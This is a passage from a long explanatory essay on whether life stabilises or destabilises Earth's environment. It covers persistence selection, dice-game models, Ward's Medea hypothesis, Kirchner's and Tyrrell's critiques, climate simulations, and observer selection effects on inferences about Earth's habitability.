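Some researchers therefore looked for selection without reproduction, called *persistence selection*, in which systems are sorted by how long they last. In *selection by survival*, many systems exist at first, the fragile ones disappear, and the rest have whatever properties helped them last.

*Sequential selection* needs only one system. Lenton and colleagues trace the idea to the homeostat, a machine that the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s from four wartime bomb-navigation devices. Whenever one of its four main variables went out of range, the machine repeatedly rewired itself at random until it reached a stable arrangement.

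For a planet, new kinds of organism replace the random wiring. A combination of organisms lasts if its effects stabilize the environment. If it degrades the environment quickly enough, most life dies, probably including the organisms responsible, and the survivors spread in a new combination. This can happen many times before a combination lasts. A near-complete snowball might be one such reset. Lenton and colleagues point out that the process stops at the first combination that is good enough. Unlike natural selection, it cannot then refine that combination.

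The random changes that produce a stable community can also lead to the extinction of all life. In a simulation called Greenhouse World, organisms alter the planet's temperature and new species arrive at random. Communities typically regained stability 10 to 30 times before another new species set off a runaway that killed everything.

### Does Gaia play dice?

*Does Gaia Play Dice?* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2024) reduces these ideas to games simple enough to solve exactly. A die stands for an inhabited planet, and the number it shows is how many steps the planet's present state will last, so a 7 represents a stable biosphere and a 1 represents one that is about to fail.

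Selection by survival is a single roll of a great many dice. After one step all the 1s disappear, after two steps the 2s, and so on. If the dice have *M* sides, the average of those left at step *t* is

$$\frac{M + t}{2}$$

With ten-sided dice, the survivors' average rises from 5.5 at the start to 7.5 at step 5 and 10 at step 10, although no die has changed its number. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares the process to pouring gravel through finer and finer sieves, which sorts the stones but cannot make a new one. Selection by survival may well explain why old inhabited planets have good regulation, but not where the regulation came from.

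Sequential selection is one die that someone rolls again each time its number runs out. An observer who looks at a random moment is more likely to see a high number, simply because high numbers stay on show for longer. A 10 is as likely as a 1 on any roll but is visible for ten times as long. The average that the observer sees is therefore

$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + M^2}{1 + 2 + \dots + M} = \frac{2M + 1}{3}$$

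For a ten-sided die this is 385/55, or 7, compared with an average roll of 5.5. The difference is again an effect of sampling. The thousandth roll is no better on average than the first, so a planet that works like this doesn't become more stable through repeated crashes. Finding it in a long stable period would tell us little about how stable it will be after the next crash.

The game also has no fatal roll. Arthur and Nicholson considered a rule that a 1 ends the game, but left it out to keep the two mechanisms separate. With that rule, only about 12 per cent of ten-sided dice would survive 20 rolls. Sequential selection likewise assumes that no crash ever makes the planet permanently uninhabitable, which Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, regard as its main weakness. This assumption is close to what the Gaia hypothesis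 was supposed to explain.

### Adding memory

Some of what evolved before a real crash remains after it. Species survive in small refuges, as they probably did under the snowball ice, microbes lie dormant as spores, and useful genes pass between unrelated bacteria. Arthur and Nicholson represented this *memory* in two further games.

In one of them, play begins with a single die, and a new die joins it whenever the highest possible number comes up. All the dice roll together and only the best result counts. With *M* sides, the number of dice after *t* steps is roughly

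$$r = 1.5\,e^{\,t/M^2}$$

and the expected result is about *Mr*/(1 + *r*). For ten-sided dice that is about 8 after 100 steps and 9.7 after 300.

In the other game there is only ever one die. It starts with one side and gains another each time its highest number comes up. A die with *M* sides needs about *M* rolls to show its highest number, and each roll lasts about *M*/2 steps, so each new side takes about *M*²/2 steps to earn. Adding these up, the die has about ∛(6*t*) sides after *t* steps, and the expected result is

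$$\frac{2\sqrt[3]{6t} + 1}{3}$$

This is about 12 after 1,000 steps and about 121 after a million, so playing a thousand times as long makes the result about ten times better. Improvement is slow because every success lengthens the wait for the next trial, but it is real and does not result from when an observer chooses to look.

Arthur uses a combination lock to show how much difference memory can make. The lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second, and must get every letter right at once, would need about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place once found, ten minutes is enough. But correct letters must rarely slip, because above a certain rate of loss the search is no better than random guessing. Arthur calls sequential selection cumulative only if enough carries over from each state to the next.

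The memory games show that a planet could improve through repeated crashes, but they assume that what it retains is helpful. The new side on the die is always the best one yet, and an extra die can only raise the highest result. The diversity stored on a real planet might also include the next rebel or ammonia-eater. The Tangled Nature model, a more detailed simulation that builds in the benefit less directly, provides some support. As populations grow in this model, newcomers find it harder to get established, and collapses become less frequent.

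Arthur and Nicholson suggest a test. If memory works as they propose, older inhabited planets should on average show stronger chemical signs of life than younger ones. The test can't be run yet because Earth is the only inhabited planet we know of.

### The song, not the singer

Doolittle has since changed sides, at least on whether Gaia is possible. *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019) concludes that the old objections, both Dawkins's and Doolittle's own, were mistaken. All known life descends from one ancestor, but some of that ancestor's neighbours must have founded lineages that later died out, so there was a population of competitors on Earth. These whole lineages could not reproduce, but they could outlast one another. A lineage that happens to acquire a trait that delays its extinction has more time to acquire others, so such traits can accumulate. This goes beyond the sieve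 because the survivors change over time.

However, competing lineages on one planet share one climate. If the ancestors of modern life had steadied the temperature, their rivals would have benefited too, just as plankton that don't spend resources making the gas benefit from those that do. A lineage can gain on its rivals by being diverse or widespread, but a mild climate gives it an advantage only if its rivals benefit less.

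Doolittle's other proposal is that natural selection acts on cycles themselves. Microbes have kept nitrogen moving between the air, the sea and living cells for some 2.7 billion years, though the species doing the work have changed greatly. Doolittle compares such a cycle to a song that outlives its singers. Each step leaves behind a substance that some organism can live on, so new species keep joining the cycle. Versions of a cycle can compete for the same limited stock of an element, and some last longer than others.

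Arthur and Wilkinson, who support Gaia, are not persuaded that the theory needs this. They argue that it makes no difference whether persistence selection counts as Darwinian, and that Doolittle says little about the physical environment and doesn't use the many existing simulations. They do agree that persistence matters and that researchers have studied it too little.

### Two cycles compete

Boyle and colleagues turned Doolittle's idea into a simulation in which an essential nutrient exists in three chemical forms. Four species of microbe, A to D, convert it from one form to another. Only some individuals in each species carry out its reaction. The nutrient can complete its cycle through the reactions of A and B, or through those of C, D and B.

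The by-products of A and B together react with a separate reservoir, which might represent a frozen store of greenhouse gas. Nothing much happens until the reservoir runs out. The climate's own feedbacks then shift it abruptly to a state that harms species C. The cycle through C and D collapses, and the one through A and B takes over.

Whether this happened depended on the relative speed of biology and climate. When the climate part of the model ran 10 times slower than the biology, the A–B cycle displaced the other. When it ran 20 times slower, the microbes produced too little by-product per generation to exhaust the reservoir, and both cycles survived. Boyle and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. In one set, they changed only the strength of the by-product and of the harm to C, keeping the advantage of carrying out each reaction the same in every species.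 Strengthening these effects still allowed one cycle to displace the other. They take this as evidence that selection acted on the cycles as well as on individual microbes.

This solves the problem of the shared climate, because the winning cycle's side effect harms its rival but not the cycle itself. But it doesn't make the planet better for life in general. After the A–B cycle won, the average amount of nutrient in the system fell. The researchers call this a form of the tragedy of the commons and describe the process as competition rather than progress towards an ideal planet.

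The team's main real-world example is the Great Oxidation Event. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen and respiration that uses it form one cycle, and the older oxygen-free ways of living form others. The oxygen cycle made most of the planet's surface uninhabitable for its competitors. Atmospheric feedbacks then kept oxygen high, though they had nothing to do with why photosynthesis evolved. The comparison fits the history well, but the team drew it after the fact and did not simulate oxygen.

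Boyle and colleagues also estimated how likely such a takeover is. A cooperative arrangement must arise, survive any local selection against it, last long enough to affect the whole planet, and then benefit from that effect, most likely because its competitors die. Their best guess for the chance of the whole sequence is about 1 in 20, but this is only a rough guide because it comes from a separate model with many assumed values. They conclude that persistence selection probably matters in rare, major upheavals rather than in everyday evolution.

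They concede that this does not remove the original problem, because "local natural selection will often favor phenotypes that ultimately destabilize" the wider environment. A microbe that reproduces faster than its neighbours will spread even if its descendants eventually ruin the climate for themselves and everything else. Persistence selection can act only afterwards, on whatever survives.

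## Has life on balance steadied its environment or wrecked it?

The palaeontologist Peter Ward built a general theory of life on the idea that natural selection can favour organisms that ruin their surroundings. He named it after Medea, the enchantress in Greek myth who killed her own children. In *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), Ward argues that the capacity to evolve, which many biologists credit with life's success, is also the source of its "suicidalness".

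### Why life would ruin its own planet

Ward starts from Darwin's observation that organisms produce more offspring than can survive. The survivors pass on the traits that helped them compete, and nothing in this process limits the harm they do together. Ward compares organisms to people, who may each try to limit their own impact while humanity as a whole changes the Earth.

*What is Medean Life* (2009), a blog post, lists Ward's predictions that populations grow beyond what their surroundings can support, that they poison themselves in a closed system, and that most of the feedbacks life produces are positive. *What is Medean Life Part Two* (2009) gives some of Ward's examples. As the north warms, dark forest replaces paler tundra and absorbs more sunlight, and warmer soil gives off more methane and nitrous oxide.

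According to Harter's (2009) review of the book, the formal hypothesis is that life's overall effect is to shorten how long Earth stays habitable. This is a stronger claim than that life sometimes causes disasters.

Ward expects life to end because of a shortage of carbon dioxide. According to Zócalo Public Square's review of *The Medea Hypothesis*, he says the gas has been declining for 200 million years and blames land plants, which speed up the weathering that removes it. The brightening Sun will speed up weathering further. Another review of the book, Korthof (2009), says plants stop photosynthesising at 150 ppm, not far below the 190 ppm of the last ice age. At 10 ppm even very simple plants fail. In climate models, photosynthesis ends in 500 to 800 million years. Oxygen would then fall to 1 per cent of the air within 20 million years, according to an announcement from the University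 of Washington, where Ward worked.

Plants alone could not lower carbon dioxide below the level they need. As the gas approached that level, they would grow less and speed up weathering less, so it would stop falling. It takes a brighter Sun to push it lower. Until the Sun brightens that much, plants keep the planet cooler by keeping carbon dioxide down.

Ward looks to human foresight for a remedy and argues that "the only fix is intelligence". People would remove carbon dioxide now, put it back when the planet needs it, and engineer microbes to produce food and energy. Ward also counts humans among the most destructive species, so this remedy depends on their ability to foresee disasters. Foresight alone is not enough, because each group can still gain by leaving prevention to others. Harter doubts that people can yet use their intelligence for the long-term good of the planet.

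### Which disasters did life cause?

Most of Ward's evidence comes from past disasters. In the table, "caused by life" means a biological change started the event, and "worsened by life" means something else started it and living things added to the damage. "Caused from outside" means life's part was small or is unproven.

| Event | Life's role, according to Ward | Grade | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
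| Methane haze, 3.7 Ga | Microbes made methane, which formed a cooling haze | Caused by life, if it happened | Very few rocks survive from this time |
| Rise of oxygen, from 2.4 Ga | Cyanobacteria poisoned older life | Caused by life | Nobody knows how much died |
| Early snowball, about 2.3 Ga | Photosynthesis stripped greenhouse gases from the air | Probably caused by life | The ice may have come before the oxygen |
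| Poisonous seas, 2 to 1 Ga | Bacteria released hydrogen sulfide | Caused by life | This was a recurring condition, not one collapse |
| Cryogenian snowballs, 717 to 635 Ma | Algae removed carbon dioxide | Caused from outside | Carbon burial may have contributed |
| Decline of microbial mats, about 600 Ma | Early animals ate them | Caused by life | Other life took their place |
| Spread of forests, about 400 Ma | Roots sped up weathering and brought on an ice age | Cooling probably caused by life | Eruptions may explain the Late Devonian extinction |
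| Warm-climate extinctions, including 252 and 201 Ma | Bacteria released hydrogen sulfide | Worsened by life | The gas's share of the deaths is unclear |
| End-Cretaceous extinction, 66 Ma | At most, life made it worse | Caused from outside | Eruptions in India may have added to it |

The end-Ordovician extinction is too poorly understood to judge life's role in it. The clearest disagreement with Ward is over the Cryogenian snowball Earth episodes, because tropical continents and fresh basalt explain the Sturtian freeze at least as well as algae do.

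The warm-climate extinctions matter most to Ward's case. Scientific American's *What if the only thing life has to fear is life itself?* reports a lecture in which Ward explained them. Volcanic warming shrinks the temperature difference between the poles and the tropics until the sea stops mixing. Bacteria then produce hydrogen sulfide, which reaches the air, poisons animals and damages the ozone layer.

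This process starts with volcanoes, though Ward described it as life killing itself off. According to the publisher's summary of the book, life caused every mass extinction but one. But 14 of 15 resulted from "Earth's own processes" according to the university's announcement, a claim that is easier to defend because those processes include eruptions.

Part of the end-Permian disaster even fits the Gaia hypothesis better. If Xu and colleagues are right that the heat lasted five million years because the forests were gone, then those forests had been keeping the planet cool.

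Ward's evidence that life was to blame mostly comes from different events than his evidence of harm. Life clearly caused the rise of oxygen, but nobody can count the species that died. Palaeontologists can count the species lost in other events, such as the extinctions 252 and 66 million years ago, but volcanoes or an asteroid started those.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

Even if life had caused every event in the table, this would not show that life tends to be destructive, because the table leaves out any disasters that life prevented. When living things damp a disturbance, they leave little trace in the rocks, so nobody can list those disasters for comparison.

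Counting feedbacks has a similar weakness. Turney (2009), reviewing Ward's *The Medea Hypothesis* for Times Higher Education, finds Ward persuasive that Earth amplifies changes more often than it damps them. But one strong negative feedback can outweigh several weak positive ones, and feedbacks that amplify warming over a century may matter little after weathering has acted for a million years. Turney also thinks Ward probably overstates how many disasters life caused.

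Korthof objects that oxygen made animals possible, so its rise counts against Ward's Medea hypothesis. Ward could answer that this didn't help the microbes that oxygen poisoned. Their deaths show that oxygen harmed life at the time, but the formal hypothesis concerns how long the planet can support any life at all. By that test, the rise of oxygen is weak evidence for Ward, since life persisted and eventually spread into new habitats.

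Considering the whole list, Harter thinks the book really argues that life occasionally destabilises stable geological cycles. Harter accepts that life goes through booms and busts, but notes that it has recovered from every bust so far.

Ward also claims that the total mass of living things has been declining for a very long time. In a comment on *What is Medean Life*, a reader named Carlos says that the model behind this claim puts all life on the continents, and that an early version assumed life grew best at 50°C. If he is right about the continents, the model is of little use for the long period when nearly all life was in the sea.

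### Feedbacks with the wrong sign

The strongest evidence against Gaia comes from comparing its predictions with measurements, and does not depend on Ward's disasters. *The Gaia Hypothesis* (Kirchner, 2003) made this comparison for several predictions. James Kirchner, an earth scientist, accepts that life strongly affects the planet and that some of its feedbacks are stabilising, but doubts that they generally are.

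One test of whether life steadies its environment used the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. By the time Kirchner wrote, the concentration had risen 35 per cent, from about 275 to 370 ppm. Land ecosystems take up about 120 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and their net uptake had increased by 2 to 3 billion tonnes, or roughly 2 per cent of that flow. The ocean's uptake had also risen by about 2 per cent. If life regulated the gas tightly, the land should have responded much more strongly than the ocean, where uptake is mainly chemical. Changes of only 3 to 4 per cent in these flows would have prevented the rise in carbon dioxide.

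This is good evidence against tight regulation over decades. It is less useful for judging weak regulation, since land and sea together were still absorbing roughly half of human emissions, and it can't be used to judge weathering, which would hardly have begun to respond.

Kirchner's second test added up the feedbacks. In 1989 Daniel Lashof had estimated the gain from biological feedbacks on global warming at 0.08 to 0.44, compared with 0.17 to 0.77 from water vapour, clouds and snow. A positive gain means that life amplifies the warming. If the physical gain is 0.5, for example, a biological gain of 0.2 increases the warming from 2 to 3.3 times what it would be without feedbacks.

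Lashof's ranges for the gains are wide, and their upper ends add up to more than 1, which would mean a runaway. Lashof gave the extra plant growth from carbon dioxide a gain of only −0.02. This growth has a much larger effect in Clarke and colleagues' 2025 model, where removing it nearly halves the climate sensitivity at which the climate becomes unstable. The net effect could therefore be smaller than Lashof thought.

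The third test used ice from Vostok in Antarctica. During the ice ages, small changes in Earth's orbit set the timing of cold and warm periods, and changes in carbon dioxide and methane made the cold periods colder and the warm periods warmer. Supporters of Gaia replied that the last million years may be an unusual time of transition, and that the hypothesis covers more than three billion years. Kirchner answered that we know the recent past best, and that poorer evidence should not make a theory more secure.

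Kirchner extends the argument to the past 300 million years, when high temperatures and high carbon dioxide also occurred together. This part is less convincing, because a burst of volcanic activity raises both even if weathering is working well to bring them down again.

### The plankton thermostat

In 1987 Robert Charlson, Lovelock and two colleagues proposed a Gaian feedback that seemed promising. Plankton produce dimethyl sulfide, a gas that forms tiny particles in the air. Water condenses on the particles, which makes clouds brighter, so they reflect more sunlight. If warmer seas led plankton to release more of the gas, the clouds would cool the sea again.

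The Vostok record, however, indicates that the gas had more effect in cold periods than in warm ones, so it would have cooled an already cold planet. Kirchner describes this thermostat as "hooked up backwards". An Antarctic core mainly records conditions in the far south, so it can't show whether the same was true of every ocean.

The link between life and clouds still stands. In *Life on Earth is hard to spot*, Lenton and colleagues say that living things have made clouds more reflective by producing such particles, and that scientists discovered much of this because the Gaia hypothesis led them to look. But this influence would act as a thermostat only if it grew when the planet was too warm and shrank when it was too cold.

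### Poor but stable

Kirchner and Ward both start from populations that grow until something stops them, but they reach different conclusions. Plankton, limited only by starvation, have taken up so much of the available nutrients that the surface water over more than half the planet is nearly a biological desert. Toby Tyrrell, of the University of Southampton, calls this "biotic plunder".

Starvation is a negative feedback, so the result is stable, but it is far from the comfortable planet that Lovelock described. Kirchner compares such regulation to parked cars that "regulate" a drunk driver's route by getting hit. The argument from surplus offspring is therefore a better reason to expect scarcity than to expect life to destroy itself.

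Kirchner adds that a biological feedback cannot push conditions past the point where the organisms responsible die out, although it can kill other organisms before then. This holds only if the change stops when the organisms causing it die out. Once ice has spread far enough to sustain its own advance, it will keep spreading even if the algae that helped to start it die.

Gaia's two main claims, that life stabilises its surroundings and that it improves them for itself, are also in tension. Organisms that improve conditions for themselves multiply and change those conditions further, which is positive feedback. Kirchner therefore considers the claims incompatible. Organisms also seem well suited to their surroundings mainly because those that were not suited died or lived elsewhere. Rainforest trees help keep the forest wet, but their need for moisture is not the reason it is wet.

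### Tyrrell's three hypotheses

Tyrrell tested Gaia against two rival hypotheses in a 2013 book. Arizona Daily Independent's *On Gaia, A Critical Investigation of the Relationship between Life and Earth* describes these rivals. The *geological* hypothesis is that geology and astronomy mainly determine conditions on Earth. The *coevolutionary* hypothesis is that life and its surroundings change each other, but nothing guarantees the planet will stay habitable.

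Times Higher Education's *On Gaia* lists three Gaian claims that Tyrrell tested: Earth is a favourable place for life, it has remained so because its environment has been stable, and life is partly responsible for that stability. Future Earth's *Gaia at 40* reports that the stronger versions of Gaia require conditions to have held steady for very long periods, but Tyrrell mostly could not find such stability. *New book finds Gaia Hypothesis implausible* (2013) gives the overall conclusion that Gaia is inconsistent with modern evidence.

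The snowball glaciations and the rise of oxygen support Tyrrell's view that Earth's environment has not been stable. The rise of oxygen also rules out a purely geological account, because cyanobacteria produced the oxygen. That leaves coevolution, which fits the evidence partly because it is compatible with so many outcomes. It allows life to steady the climate in one period and wreck it in another, without predicting when either will happen.

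### When regulation appears in a model

Alcabes, Olson and Abbot (2019), in *Robustness of Gaian Feedbacks to Climate Perturbations*, studied which simulated planets end up with stabilising life. They used ExoGaia, a model in which microbes eat one gas and give off another, and mutations change which gases these are. Some gases trap heat and others reflect sunlight. The planet's temperature *T*, in the model's own units, follows

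$$(1 - I)\,T = (1 - R)\,F$$

where *F* is the heating from outside, *I* is the share of heat that the air retains and *R* is the share of sunlight that it reflects. All the microbes do best at *T* = 1,000, and *F* starts at 500.

Alcabes and colleagues simulated 100 planets with different chemistry and tried to start life on each one ten times. They then repeated the experiment with sudden or gradual changes in *F*. Some planets kept life in all ten attempts, others lost it every time, and the rest had mixed results. With a sudden 10 per cent increase in heating, all ten attempts succeeded on 23 planets. They conclude that Gaian feedbacks are "not inevitable", even without any disturbance. In earlier work with the model, Nicholson and colleagues (2018) found that these feedbacks were more likely on planets where more chemical reactions linked the gases.

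Life consistently survived sudden changes in heating of about 15 per cent in either direction, but a sudden change of about 30 per cent killed it on every planet. When the heating increased gradually, it took a rise of 140 per cent to kill life on every planet.

The equation explains the limit on gradual change. If the air reflects nothing, keeping *T* at 1,000 when *F* is 500 requires *I* = 0.5. As *F* rises, the microbes must remove heat-trapping gas, and at *F* = 1,000, a rise of 100 per cent, none is left. They could go further only by adding reflective gas, which they failed to do on the scale required. A sudden change of 30 per cent is well below this limit, so it must have killed them because they could not adjust fast enough.

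The ExoGaia model is favourable to Gaia in one respect, because its microbes all share one fixed temperature preference, which excludes the destructive "rebel" microbes of the earlier Flask model. It also leaves out weathering, and nobody knows how long one of its time steps would be on a real planet. The model shows that the same biology can lead to regulation on one planet and extinction on another, but not how common either outcome is.

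### An Earth without life

Another way to measure life's contribution is to model Earth without it. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a planet from its core to its atmosphere. In the model, volcanoes supply carbon dioxide, and rocks on land and on the sea floor remove it. The air contains nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water vapour, but no oxygen.

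In a model without life, sunlight increases by about 45 per cent over 4.5 billion years, yet the average surface temperature stays between 12 and 24°C. Carbon dioxide falls from about 1 bar early on to the preindustrial level of 0.00028 bar, because volcanic emissions fall and weathering responds to the brighter Sun. Ward blames life for this long decline, but the model produces it without any. Plants may still have made the real decline steeper.

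The match with the present Earth is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers adjusted the model to produce it. They tuned the clouds to give the right final temperature, which left only 8 per cent cloud cover, and tuned the volcanic emissions to give the right carbon dioxide level. They also adjusted the ocean chemistry. They did not test the model against evidence from the early Earth. The steadiness of the temperature during the simulation is more informative than its final value.

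The model's result depends on today's rate of weathering on land, which plants and soil microbes probably increase. Field estimates of that increase vary by a factor of nearly 100. If life speeds up weathering tenfold, a lifeless Earth would have to warm until the heat made weathering ten times faster. If weathering speeds up by 15 per cent per degree, as in the 1981 model, that takes about 16°C of warming, and the oceans remain liquid. At the 2023 estimate of 3.2 per cent per degree, it takes more than 70°C. The weathering formula is not reliable over such a large temperature range, but the gap shows how strongly the result depends on the assumed sensitivity to temperature. Sea-floor weathering would reduce the warming in both cases.

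Coy and colleagues' lifeless planets, which had no sea-floor weathering, were much less stable. Together, the two studies suggest that a lifeless planet can stay habitable if it has a good enough supply of fresh rock.

Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues' result counts against the claim that a planet needs life to keep liquid water for billions of years. It also weakens Harter's suggestion that Earth might have overheated without life. But it does not show that life contributed little on the real Earth, because life could have done most of the stabilizing even if nonliving processes would have been enough. The researchers accept that life may have made the climate more stable.

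The model also cannot show whether the Gaia or Medea hypothesis is right, because its simulated history is much smoother than Earth's, which includes at least two global freezes and millions of years of extreme heat. Comparing the hypotheses requires knowing whether such episodes are rarer or more frequent on planets with life, and the model cannot yet simulate a planet freezing over and thawing.

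### What decides between Gaia and Medea?

Lenton and colleagues argue that life can stabilise, destabilise or actively regulate its surroundings. They think persistence selection favours stabilising effects but sometimes fails to do so, and they see current human activity as one such failure.

Others have also treated Gaia and Medea as descriptions of different conditions. *when I was sick I had a fever* (2019), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, quotes a reviewer of Ward's book who asks when biological systems are Gaian and when they are Medean. It also quotes Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook's 2009 Cronus hypothesis, which puts the two at opposite ends of a spectrum. In their account, species appear and die out much as individuals do in a population, and the balance shifts with conditions.

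Whether life steadies or wrecks its environment depends largely on whether the organisms that cause a change also suffer from it. Microbes that convert nitrogen from the air into usable forms lose their advantage once those forms are plentiful, so their effect limits itself. Cyanobacteria released oxygen, which harmed their competitors more than themselves, and no similar check stopped them.

Whether life steadies its environment also depends on speed. A harmful effect can limit the organisms that cause it only if it affects them before the planet crosses a threshold. In the ExoGaia model, microbes that could offset a slow doubling of the heating died after a sudden rise of 30 per cent.

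The same organisms can also steady or disrupt their environment depending on the state of the planet. In the Daisyworld model, white daisies steady the temperature until the sun becomes too bright, and then their deaths speed up the warming. In Hülse and Ridgwell's model, the burial of dead plankton after a warm spell helps restore the climate when the sea is rich in oxygen, but can overcool the planet when the sea has less oxygen.

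## What does our existence prove about Earth's stability?

Earth has stayed habitable for more than 3 billion years, whether life helped or hindered. One might naturally infer that the planet is robust, because a fragile one would have become uninhabitable long ago.

Earth scientists make a more careful version of this argument, which Toby Tyrrell describes and then qualifies in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (2020). If the carbon entering the air and sea differed from the carbon leaving by 25 per cent, and nothing corrected the imbalance, the oceans would freeze within a few million years or boil away within a few tens of millions. Life has lasted at least a hundred times longer than that, so these scientists conclude that strong negative feedbacks must have been at work throughout.

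If Earth had frozen for good a billion years ago, nobody would be here to record it. *Observer selection* therefore biases our evidence about Earth's stability, because observers can only find themselves where observers were able to survive.

### A thousand planets

Suppose simple life begins on 1,000 planets, and observers appear only on those that stay habitable for 3 billion years. If all the planets are robust, each with a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, about 900 end up with observers. If all are fragile, each with a 1 per cent chance, about 10 do. But observers on those 10 planets find the same unbroken record of life as observers on the 900. As with selection by survival, no one observes the planets that failed, but their absence doesn't make the survivors any more stable.

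Bayes' rule shows how far the record should change someone's mind. Start with even odds between "robust" and "fragile". Ignoring the selection effect, the probability that planets are robust becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 0.989$$

Now take into account that any observer is certain to find that their own planet survived. The chance of that finding is 1 under both hypotheses, so the probability is

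$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5$$

The same 3 billion years are close to proof in one calculation and worthless in the other. The difference is whether our existence itself counts as evidence, and philosophers have two main rules for deciding this:

- **Self-sampling assumption:** think of yourself as a random draw from all the observers who actually exist.
- **Self-indication assumption:** think of yourself as a random draw from all the observers who might have existed, which favours hypotheses with more observers.

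Under self-indication, robust planets produce 90 times as many inhabited worlds, so the answer returns to 98.9 per cent. Under self-sampling, the number of observers doesn't matter as long as there are some. The answer then depends on how many planets had a chance to produce them:

| Planets that start with life | Probability of "robust", self-sampling | Probability of "robust", self-indication |
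|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 91% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 61% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 98.9% |

With one fragile planet, it would be surprising for anyone to exist at all. With 1,000, somebody almost certainly gets lucky.

The self-sampling figures also assume that you compare yourself only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. This comparison group is called your *reference class*, and choosing a different one would change the figures.

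The two rules give the same answer if we already know that planets differ in stability. If 500 of the 1,000 are robust and 500 fragile, about 450 robust planets and 5 fragile ones keep their life, so 99 per cent of inhabited planets are robust. Survival is therefore good evidence that Earth is more stable than the average planet. The rules differ on how much it reveals about planets in general, and so on how high that average is.

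Simpson (2016), in *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life*, looks for a clue in our timing. Observers took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which may stay habitable for 5 billion in all. Suppose observers always need 4 billion years, and the number of planets that stay habitable for a time *t* falls off beyond that as 1/*t*<sup>α</sup>. The average planet with observers then stays habitable for

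$$4 \times \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha - 2} \text{ billion years}$$

With α = 6 this is 5 billion years, as on Earth. Long-lived planets would then be rare, since only 1 in 32 of those that last 4 billion years would last 8 billion. But Earth is a single case, and we could also have arrived late if intelligent life needs several unlikely steps, which would usually take most of the time available.

### How often would Earth survive a second run?

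Tyrrell simulated a population of planets that differ, using one equation for temperature:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = f(T) + \phi t$$

Here *f*(*T*) is the combined effect of all the planet's feedbacks at temperature *T*, and φ is a slow push, such as from a brightening star. To make a planet, the program picks between 2 and 20 evenly spaced temperatures from −10 to 60°C and draws a random rate of warming or cooling at each one. By chance, some planets get a stable state and others are prone to run away.

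Each run starts at a random temperature and includes random shocks that represent events such as eruptions and asteroid strikes. On average, a run has 12,000 small shocks of about 2°C, 220 medium ones of about 8°C, and two or three large ones of about 32°C. A run succeeds if the temperature stays between −10 and 60°C for 3 billion years.

Tyrrell generated 100,000 planets and ran each one 100 times with different shocks and starting temperatures. Only 1.45 per cent of the 10 million runs succeeded. The table compares the results with those expected at the same success rate if luck alone, or the planet's feedbacks alone, had determined every outcome.

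| | Luck alone | Simulation | Feedbacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets that succeeded at least once | about 77,000 | 8,710 | 1,450 |
| Planets that succeeded all 100 times | 0 | 1 | 1,450 |
| Chance of succeeding again after one success | 1.45% | 39% | 100% |

Some planets never succeeded, one always did, and the rest had success rates in between. In a sample of 200 planets, 15 succeeded at least once, and the best of them succeeded in 60 of its 100 runs.

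One success raised a planet's estimated chance from 1.45 to 39 per cent, so a long record of life really is evidence of stability. But a planet that had succeeded was still more likely to fail than to succeed if it ran again. (The 39 per cent refers to living through the same 3 billion years with different luck, so it isn't a forecast for the next 3 billion.)

In a separate test with milder shocks, a planet with no feedbacks survived none of its 1,000 runs, while one designed to have strong negative feedback at every temperature survived all 1,000. This supports the Earth scientists' inference that some stabilising feedback existed, but not the further inference that it was strong enough to make survival inevitable.

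Tyrrell changed the model's assumptions in 37 ways, and the results fell between pure luck and pure feedback every time. That consistency is unsurprising, because a model whose planets have varied feedbacks and suffer random shocks of very different sizes is unlikely to produce anything else. The success rates varied greatly between versions, so 39 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the real Earth.

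Earth would also have failed the standard test, which sets a lower limit of −10°C. Models put its average temperature during the Sturtian glaciation at about −46°C, yet life survived. Tyrrell did try a range from −70 to 150°C, and again got an intermediate result.

The headline of the University of Southampton's *Chance played a major role in keeping Earth fit for life* (2020) is slightly stronger than the paper's title, which has only "a role". In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, Tyrrell recalls being "shot down" for suggesting even that at a meeting of mostly Earth scientists, who almost never mention observer selection. Noah Planavsky of Yale told the Earth and space science magazine Eos that researchers hadn't tried to think meaningfully about the role of chance.

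### The luck of drifting continents

In Tyrrell's model, luck comes mainly as sudden shocks. Coy and colleagues simulated lifeless planets where luck acts more slowly, through the drift of continents. Between 2 and 12 round continents move at random over an Earth-sized planet. Weathering speeds up when they collide and slows after they separate. Each run lasts up to 4 billion years, and fails if the average temperature reaches 40°C, too hot for most complex life, or falls to 0°C, where the researchers assume a snowball begins.

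| Conditions | Runs that survived |
|---|---|
| Collisions are the only source of fresh minerals | 16% |
| Old soils always keep about 2% fresh minerals | 95% |
| As above, with a brightening Sun and declining volcanic emissions | 32% |
| As above, with sea-floor weathering that speeds up with warmth | 97% |

The runs with a changing Sun cover the last 3 billion years. Without responsive sea-floor weathering, 48 per cent of them ended in a snowball. The researchers count that as a failure, even though Earth has recovered from at least two snowballs.

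The continents drift at random in all four cases, but luck matters much less when the feedbacks are strong. How lucky Earth had to be therefore depends largely on physical facts, such as how strongly sea-floor weathering responds to temperature. Geologists don't yet know the strength of that response well, but they could learn it from rocks and experiments, without any theory about observers. Coy and colleagues consider it an open question whether survivorship bias has led people to overrate the weathering thermostat.

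### Catastrophes missing from the record

Observer selection might also distort the record of past disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for catastrophes that we can't find in our past because they would have prevented us from existing. Ćirković published an early version of the idea in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), using the asteroid strike of 66 million years ago as an example.

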